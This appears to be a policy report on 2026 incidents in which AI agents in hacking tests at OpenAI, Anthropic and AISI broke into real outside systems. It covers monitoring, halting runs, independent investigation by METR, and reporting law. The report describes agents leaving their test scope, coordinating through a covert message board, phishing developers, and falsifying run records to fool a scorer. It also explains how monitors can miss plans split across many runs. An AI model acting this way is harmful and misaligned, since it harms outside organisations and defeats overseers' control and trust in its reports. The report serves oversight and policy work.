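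Monitors have an advantage in tests on past incidents, because their builders know what to look for. OpenAI acknowledges that it used hindsight from its investigation to make its monitors better at finding the kinds of behaviour that occurred in the incident. Anthropic's results fit this pattern. It built its halting monitors after the incidents, and they caught all three cases. It had not designed auto mode or the later review around the incidents, and each did poorly on one case.

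Three cases are also very few, since a monitor that catches only half of such incidents would still catch all three about one time in eight (0.5³). Anthropic could get a fairer result from the fourth incident if nobody had used it to develop the monitors. Better still, testers could stage violations in sealed environments without warning the people on call, which would also test whether anyone responds. OpenAI plans something similar, with automated programs that regularly test whether its controls work.

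### The new live monitoring

OpenAI already had a large monitoring programme before the summer, but most of it was not aimed at tests. IT Brief UK's *OpenAI monitors internal coding agents for risky conduct* (2026) described a system, built on the GPT-5.4 Thinking model, that reviewed employees' sessions with coding agents after they ended and sent suspicious ones to people. According to SecurityBrief New Zealand, the system covered tens of millions of sessions in five months and raised about 1,000 moderate alerts, many of them from deliberate tests by staff. That is roughly seven a day, few enough for people to read. A hacking test would probably produce far more alerts, because the agent's task is to attack.

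The new system works in stages so that OpenAI doesn't have to run an expensive model on everything. According to OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026), small detectors examine the model's internal activity at every token it produces. They pass anything suspicious to increasingly capable automated investigators, which examine the reasoning, the actions and the whole sequence of events. OpenAI requires this monitoring for all reinforcement learning and tests that use tools and involve models at least as capable as GPT-5.6 Sol. For Astra, it covers all work with tools. Monitoring adds roughly 20% to the computing cost of running the monitored models.

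The investigators look at whole sequences of actions because single steps can seem harmless. PHASEONE10841 started the main message board by creating a folder, and Mythos 5 began its preparations for the malicious package by looking for an email address. On 20 July, the day before it disclosed the Hugging Face incident, OpenAI published an account of earlier problems with a long-running model that it had stopped using internally for a time. OpenAI concluded that safeguards must also address the question "what outcome is this sequence of actions working toward?" Even a monitor that follows a whole run could miss a plan that agents divide among hundreds of runs.

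Anthropic has put a version of its halting classifier into its training environments, modified to avoid giving the model an incentive to evade it. It has also extended after-the-fact reviews to most other internal use of its leading models as agents. AISI said in August that it was introducing monitoring that can flag or block actions outside a test's scope while the test runs.

### False alarms

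A monitor that stops runs must raise far fewer false alarms than one that only writes reports. Suppose it wrongly flags one in 1,000 harmless actions, and any flag ends the run. A harmless run of 200 actions would have an 82% chance of finishing (0.999^200), but one of 2,000 actions would have only about a 14% chance. For 95% of harmless 2,000-action runs to finish, the monitor could wrongly flag only about one action in 39,000.

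These mistakes would also distort the results. The longest runs tend to come from the hardest tasks, so counting wrongly stopped runs as failures would understate a model's ability mainly on hard tasks, where testers most want to know its limits. Testers therefore need to count halted runs separately from failures and repeat any that a monitor stopped by mistake.

False alarms also affect the people who answer them, since someone who has dismissed many may well dismiss a real one. If one in 10,000 simulations had an incident, which is Irregular's upper limit, a monitor that caught every incident and wrongly flagged 1% of the other runs would raise about 100 false alarms for each real one. Anthropic's reviewers had wrongly dismissed some warnings about training environments, and the company is now tightening the criteria for dismissing a flag.

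Good containment makes monitoring much easier, so the least contained tests, which most need good monitoring, are also the hardest to monitor. In the freight company exercise, the agent has no legitimate reason to contact an outside address, so a simple rule can end the run at the first attempt with almost no false alarms. AISI's agents were allowed to download tools from the internet, so a monitor would have had to tell whether an agent was visiting GitHub to download software or to attack someone's project.

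### Who can stop a run

An alert is of little use unless someone is required to act on it. A more sensitive detector wouldn't have helped OpenAI on 27 June, because its responders had already found the message board and still let the run continue.

OpenAI's monitoring system is meant to issue an alert within 30 minutes of finding something worrying. For the most severe alerts, it pages the safety, security and research teams. Under a new rule, they are expected to pause the activity unless they can establish within another 30 minutes that the alarm is false. They couldn't have shown that an alarm was false on 27 June, because the agents really were using the package server to reach other machines.

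But the rule applies only to the most severe alerts, such as a likely breach of a critical security boundary. If the system had rated the June scan as moderate, the run could have continued as before. OpenAI is still developing the framework that will set these levels and plans to include unauthorised coordination between agents among the triggers.

Even an hour may be too long, since Opus 4.7 could take between 61 and 207 actions in that time by the estimate above. OpenAI is working on a way to end tests automatically if nobody answers a page, and eventually wants fully automatic shutdown for severe problems. Anthropic's halting monitors already stop the task before a person reviews it. Stopping first seems better for hacking tests, because a tester can repeat a run that was stopped by mistake, whereas a run that wrongly continues can harm people outside the test.

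People still need authority to stop more than the run that caused the alert. AISI ended all its runs within an hour, although the agents in most of them had done nothing wrong. This also stopped any agents that might have picked up the accounts left on GitHub. OpenAI is building a tool to find and halt every test of a given type across the company. Whoever uses it should be able to act without asking a manager whose release depends on the results, especially if executives really did tell worried employees that testing had to move as fast as possible.

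The decision to restart a test matters as much as the decision to stop it. When OpenAI resumed its hacking tests on 7 July, the leaders of the response still didn't know about the message board. The company's new response plan is meant to settle who can order a stop and who can approve a restart. It would be useful to require that whoever approves a restart can explain what the agents were doing when the alert came.

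## Who investigates, who is told and what the law requires

Most of the people who investigate when a test goes wrong work for the organisation that ran it, as does whoever approves a restart. Outsiders have mainly seen what that organisation chose to show them. No law required OpenAI or Anthropic to give METR access, so METR had to agree terms with each.

### METR's case for independent investigation

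On 28 July, a week after OpenAI's disclosure, METR argued that AI companies should keep systematic records of agents acting against human intentions and investigate the worst cases in depth. It wanted independent researchers to lead those investigations, or at least to review them closely.

According to The Decoder, METR thought an investigation should establish which models took part, what safeguards were on, how the agents' reasoning developed, and whether they would have behaved worse in other circumstances. It should also find the cause by checking whether particular training runs had reinforced the behaviour, and assess whether the developer's planned fix would address that.

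Finding the cause requires much more access. Transcripts can show that an agent recognised it was outside its task, but usually not why training left it willing to continue. METR therefore wanted investigators to be able to run the models involved, interview staff and search training data for similar cases. Ideally, investigators would also test the effect of removing parts of the training data. METR expected a full investigation to take weeks or months, but suggested that narrower ones could get basic facts out sooner.

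The summer's events support METR's argument. Anthropic took six weeks to withdraw an explanation that had favoured its models, and METR disagreed with OpenAI about what most of the agents at Hugging Face were trying to achieve. But METR has an interest in the matter, since it does this kind of work. METR's *Updates* (2026), a list of its publications, records about $71 million in funding commitments over six months, partly for investigating AI incidents.

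### Six days at OpenAI

OpenAI originally planned a two-day visit ending on 31 July. If the investigation had stopped there, METR and its Redwood colleague would have had only the first, far less complete set of transcripts. OpenAI invited them back twice and supplied the fuller set for the last visit, on 15 and 16 August. METR accepted free API credits but no payment.

Six of the seven agreed questions resembled ones METR had proposed in July. OpenAI asked for the seventh, about whether ExploitGym had contributed to the behaviour. That question was reasonable, but it was also the one most likely to put some of the blame outside OpenAI's models. The agreement let METR investigate much of what had happened but little of the cause. It excluded questions about how the behaviour had arisen in training, whether it belonged to a broader pattern, and whether OpenAI's planned fixes would work.

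METR could describe the general terms of its access, and OpenAI could redact anything non-public. The investigators' private report quoted more than 100 passages of the agents' reasoning, but OpenAI limited the public version to 30, and METR paraphrased some of the others. METR said at the top of the report that, except where noted, OpenAI had removed nothing else important to the report's conclusions.

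METR also acknowledged that its report might discourage other developers from inviting outsiders in, and that knowing this affected its judgment calls during drafting and redaction. It stands by its main conclusions. In US aviation, the National Transportation Safety Board can investigate a crash without an invitation from the airline, so it has less reason to worry about being invited back.

### Wider access at Anthropic

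METR's agreement with Anthropic gives METR an initial eight weeks to investigate, more than nine times as long as it spent at OpenAI. The agreement covers transcripts from outside the period of the break-ins, and Anthropic lets its employees share confidential information with the investigators. Anthropic says it intends to give METR as much time as METR considers necessary, although an extension formally requires both sides to agree.

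Anthropic announced the agreement on 9 September. If the eight weeks began then, they ended in early November. In late November, METR's list of publications included no report on the break-ins, but it also left out the August report on OpenAI, so METR may have published a report without listing it. METR may also have extended the investigation or still be writing it up.

In October, Anthropic gave METR researchers employee-level access to its internal systems for safety reviews, according to *Anthropic Grants AI Safety Evaluator METR Employee-Level System Access* (Abdullahi, 2026). Two METR reviews of Anthropic's August risk report show how the terms have changed. For the first, published on 20 October, Anthropic could veto publication. *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026) states that Anthropic redacted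 nothing and that the reviewers changed none of their conclusions.

The second review came out on 5 November. Anthropic could still redact non-public information, but METR could disclose any redactions and say whether the missing material mattered. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agrees that the catastrophic risk from Anthropic's models in mid-July was low, but considers it plausible that the models had already crossed the company's early warning threshold. Under the older terms, Anthropic could have blocked such a finding, though there is no sign that it would have.

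### The review at AISI

AISI said in August that it planned to commission a review by METR but had not yet decided its scope. It has since agreed to give METR access to the transcripts of the GitHub attack. METR's November list includes no findings from this review either.

By early August, AISI had also begun scanning about 40,000 of its own older evaluation samples for similar behaviour, according to The Record's *Anthropic AI agent faked identities, phished real developers*.

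AISI's August account also showed a limit on what outside testers can see. A smaller Anthropic model had summarised Mythos 5's reasoning. At one point the smaller model appeared to refuse to continue because the plan involved social engineering, but it then resumed the summary. At OpenAI, METR had raw chains of thought, which don't depend on what a second model includes.

### Why companies limit access

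OpenAI cited intellectual property for several of the redactions, including the agents' exact budget sizes and details of how it trained the research model. Encrypting that model reduced the risk of further harm but also ruled out experiments. OpenAI was still doing its own investigation, so its staff were assembling evidence for METR while trying to understand it themselves.

Security is another reason to be careful, since an investigator that holds several companies' secrets is an attractive target. METR disclosed in August that attackers had stolen one of its keys for using public models and later probed its publicly accessible systems. METR believes they reached nothing sensitive.

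These are good reasons to redact a number or make investigators work on the premises, but weaker reasons to exclude the week after the Hugging Face attack, when the agents got deeper into OpenAI's own systems. OpenAI already trusted the same investigators with unredacted transcripts, and could have let them examine that week while still redacting what they published.

### Three dismissals at OpenAI

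An investigation also depends on what employees feel able to tell the investigators. On 1 October, The Wall Street Journal reported that OpenAI had dismissed three safety researchers for allegedly sharing confidential information with an outside AI safety organisation. In an open letter a week later, the three, Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni, denied mishandling sensitive information, according to Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Fired Safety Researchers Deny Misconduct* (2026).

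OpenAI says its investigation found violations of "clear policies on handling sensitive information" and that the dismissals "were not about safety concerns or speaking out". It has not publicly explained what each researcher did. Chan (2026), in *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks*, reports that Korbak was told he was fired for how he had communicated with METR. Korbak replied that talking to METR was his job. Balesni had been working with other companies on ensuring that AI systems can still be monitored and, according to the letter, had removed sensitive details from materials before sharing them. He believes OpenAI fired the three for putting safety ahead of its near-term interests.

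Outsiders can't judge this dispute without seeing the policies and the messages. Even if OpenAI had valid grounds, it may have made other employees more cautious. The researchers wrote that their former colleagues had become afraid to speak and work in ways that had been normal at the company. That fear could make future investigations harder, because METR relied on conversations with OpenAI researchers to understand its data.

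With clear written permission, like the permission Anthropic gave its staff, employees would know what they could tell an evaluator, and the company could more easily show that someone had gone too far. OpenAI has not stopped working with METR altogether. On 22 October, METR published a three-week study of OpenAI's monitoring, done with Redwood.

### What the EU can demand

The European Commission can investigate without being invited. Under the EU's AI Act, companies that supply the most advanced general-purpose models must assess and reduce the risk of large-scale harm. These risks include loss of control and cyber offence, according to the Commission's *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements*. The companies must also secure their models and report serious incidents without undue delay.

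The Act defines a serious incident by its consequences, which include death or serious harm to health, serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, serious harm to property or the environment, and breaches of legal duties that protect fundamental rights. The break-in at Hugging Face does not clearly fit any of these, although exposing personal data might count as a breach of those duties.

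OpenAI, Anthropic and Google have also signed a voluntary code of practice, as Lawfare's *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?* notes. The code is more specific about cyberattacks. Under it, companies are asked to send a first report within five days of learning that their model was involved in a serious cybersecurity breach. Anthropic had identified three break-ins by 24 July. If the code covered them, Anthropic had until 29 July to tell the Commission's AI Office. It told the public on 30 July. Google didn't disclose Gemini's break-ins publicly until September, but a report to a regulator can be confidential, so late publication doesn't prove that a company missed a deadline.

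The AI Office has had formal enforcement powers over these models since 2 August 2026. It can demand information and evaluate a model itself or appoint independent experts to do it, and the Commission can fine a company up to 3% of its yearly sales. Elisabetta Righini, a lawyer at Sidley Austin, told The Next Web that refusing a request, giving misleading answers or blocking an evaluation "is finable on its own".

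WSGR Data Advisor (2026), a law firm's publication, notes that models on the market before August 2025 generally have until August 2027 to comply. The models in the summer's incidents are newer, so the extension shouldn't apply to them.

### The Commission's inquiry so far

The Commission was already talking to both companies on 31 July, according to Foo's *EU in talks with OpenAI, Anthropic after rogue AI agent hacks*. By early September, it had sent its first requests for information under the new powers. The Commission did not name the recipients, according to Nemko Digital's *EU AI Act Enforcement Starts With AI Lab Security Requests* (2026).

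Euronews named OpenAI and Anthropic in October. The AI Office had judged the documents the two companies supplied voluntarily to be insufficient, according to *'AI must remain under human direction'* (Constantin, 2026). Henna Virkkunen, the Commission's technology chief, said the requests to developers covered security, outside evaluation and monitoring of how models are used. One question was whether models run in environments they cannot escape.

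Bloomberg then reported on 4 December that the Commission was preparing formal investigations of both companies. These could open in December or slip to January, according to *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom* (Stanciuc, 2026). But a Commission spokesperson said it had only sent requests for information and was assessing the replies. By 6 December the Commission had not announced a formal investigation.

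### Does the law cover a test?

Some lawyers think the AI Act doesn't cover these incidents, because it exempts research, testing and development done on a model before it goes on the market. OpenAI never intended to sell the research model that did most of the damage at Hugging Face, and Anthropic's break-ins happened during the kind of tests it runs before release.

The exemption doesn't cover testing in real-world conditions, which the Act defines as a temporary trial of a system for its intended purpose outside a laboratory or simulation. The incidents don't obviously meet this definition, because although the agents attacked real systems, they did so during exercises that OpenAI and Anthropic had planned as simulations.

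The Commission has a better argument over GPT-5.6 Sol, because customers could already use the model when its agents joined the attack. OpenAI therefore can't easily describe that part of the test as research on a model not yet on the market. But Sol agents played only a small part in the attack, and OpenAI had switched off their usual filters.

People familiar with the Commission's plans made a broader argument to Bloomberg, that the incidents could count as a failure to assess risk during internal research. The issue would then be how the company handles risk overall, rather than the status of each model. This argument fits the law's purpose well, because a developer is most likely to discover a dangerous tendency before release. But it also greatly narrows the exemption, and a court might decide that legislators meant to exempt such research.

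The companies could also contest a fine on grounds of timing. The known break-ins took place before 2 August, when the Commission gained the power to impose fines, although the duties on new models had applied for a year by then. A fine for a misleading answer given in the autumn would be harder to contest.

### California and New York

The main US rules on reporting such incidents come from the states. California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, applies to developers of the most computationally expensive models. New York's RAISE Act builds on it and is due to take effect in January 2027. As enacted, their deadlines compare with the European code as follows:

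| Rule | Deadline for a report | Recipient | Status in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU code of practice | 5 days for a serious cybersecurity breach | AI Office | Voluntary; signed by OpenAI, Anthropic and Google |
| California's SB 53 | 15 days; 24 hours if there is an imminent danger to life | Office of Emergency Services; for imminent danger, a suitable public authority | In force |
| New York's RAISE Act | 72 hours | A new office in the Department of Financial Services | Due in January 2027 |

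The definitions of what must be reported matter more than the deadlines for reporting it. California requires reports of "critical safety incidents", most of which involve death, injury or catastrophic harm, and nothing of that kind happened in the summer.

One category covers a model that uses deception against its own developer to subvert controls or monitoring, in a way that shows a materially increased risk of catastrophe, even if no harm occurs. The law leaves out tests designed to provoke such deception. OpenAI's agents might qualify, because some of them falsified records of their runs and ExploitGym was not a test of deception. But the agents were mostly trying to fool a scoring program, and OpenAI could argue that this did not materially increase the risk of catastrophe. Anthropic's break-ins probably fall outside the category, since the company found no attempt by Claude to hide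 its actions.

If the takeover of OpenAI's package server did count, and OpenAI discovered it on 5 July, the report was due by 20 July, the day OpenAI learned of the connection with Hugging Face. California might then have received a report about the server before anyone knew who had attacked Hugging Face. The public might still not have seen it, because the law exempts individual reports from public-records requests.

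California also requires large developers to submit regular summaries of their assessments of catastrophic risk from using their own models internally. This requirement covers some of what the EU's research exemption may leave out. The state's whistleblower protection is narrower. It covers certain disclosures to the state attorney general, federal authorities and people inside the company with the power to act, but not disclosures to outside evaluators such as METR.

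None of the rules in the table requires a developer to notify the organisation its agent attacked. Two of the organisations attacked by Anthropic's agents had noticed nothing before the company contacted them. Under EU data protection law, an organisation whose personal data has been exposed may have to notify its regulator within 72 hours of finding out, but it can't report a breach it doesn't know about. The rules in the table also place their reporting duties on developers, so a testing firm like Irregular can misconfigure an exercise for several developers without having to report it under those rules.

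### Who is liable for a break-in

An agent cannot be prosecuted or sued, so liability depends on the people and companies behind it. Hacking laws generally require a guilty state of mind. The US Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, for example, applies to someone who intentionally accesses a computer without authorisation, and some of its offences require intent to cause damage.

The UK's Computer Misuse Act has a similar requirement. Someone who causes a computer to seek access to data commits the basic offence only if they intend to secure access and know that it is unauthorised. AISI's staff meant their agents to break into a cyber range that AISI controlled. A prosecutor would struggle to show that they knew the agents would try to get into a stranger's GitHub project.

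The Cabinet Office, which now oversees AISI, did not immediately respond when The Record asked whether anyone had contacted the police about possible offences. Britain had no AI law comparable to the EU's when the test went wrong. Much of Britain's published response has come from AISI itself, including its offer in October to develop voluntary best practice with companies.

A victim could instead sue for negligence, arguing that the tester failed to take reasonable care. Intent would matter less than whether the tester should have foreseen the harm, which makes the missed warnings important. OpenAI's responders had seen agents misusing the package server two weeks before the break-in at Hugging Face, and Anthropic had an unread transcript of a break-in from January. After July, every developer would find it harder to argue that such an attack was unforeseeable.

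The victim would still have to prove losses that a court will compensate. Hugging Face had to rebuild machines and replace credentials, but many US courts limit negligence claims for purely financial losses. A claim under the federal hacking law could cover some of those costs, but it would again raise the problem of intent. Bot Mutiny's *EU AI Office Questions OpenAI, Anthropic* (2026) mentions a Hugging Face lawsuit, so a court may have to address some of these questions.

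The experiments on what the models believed would probably have limited weight in such a case, because a court would be more interested in what the staff knew. But if a developer's own research shows that a model often attacks people it describes as real, the developer can't later say it had no reason to expect such an attack.

### Amodei's proposals

Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, proposed in November that the law require some of what companies now do voluntarily. *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) calls for mandatory risk assessments, outside testing and evaluators stationed inside the leading laboratories. Amodei also wants the government to be able to block risky training, and developers to wait perhaps 60 to 90 days before letting a much stronger model help build the next one. He opposes a general pause.

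Mandatory evaluators would not have to depend on invitations, as METR does, but their presence alone might not have prevented the summer's attacks. OpenAI's own responders had a warning in June and let the run continue. An evaluator would have needed the authority to stop it, or at least someone outside the company to report to. More outside testing also carries risk, since most of the known break-ins happened in exercises built by Irregular, an outside tester. The proposals would therefore work best alongside strict rules for isolating the tests.

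David Sacks, an adviser to President Trump, called the plan "regulatory capture", Axios reported in December in *AI leaders beg*. Regulatory capture is when an industry shapes regulation to serve its own interests, often at the expense of smaller competitors. The concern is reasonable because Anthropic already gives METR employee-level access, so a law requiring something similar would cost it less than it would cost a rival starting from nothing. If compliance cost $10 million a year, that would be 0.1% of revenue for a company with $10 billion in revenue and 10% for one with $100 million.

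Legislators can reduce that advantage by exempting smaller companies from the heaviest duties, as California does for developers with revenue of $500 million or less. They can also stop companies from choosing their own evaluators or vetoing the evaluators' reports. Anthropic's commercial interest is a good reason to examine those details, but it doesn't make independent access less useful. Anthropic's own models would be subject to the same inspections.
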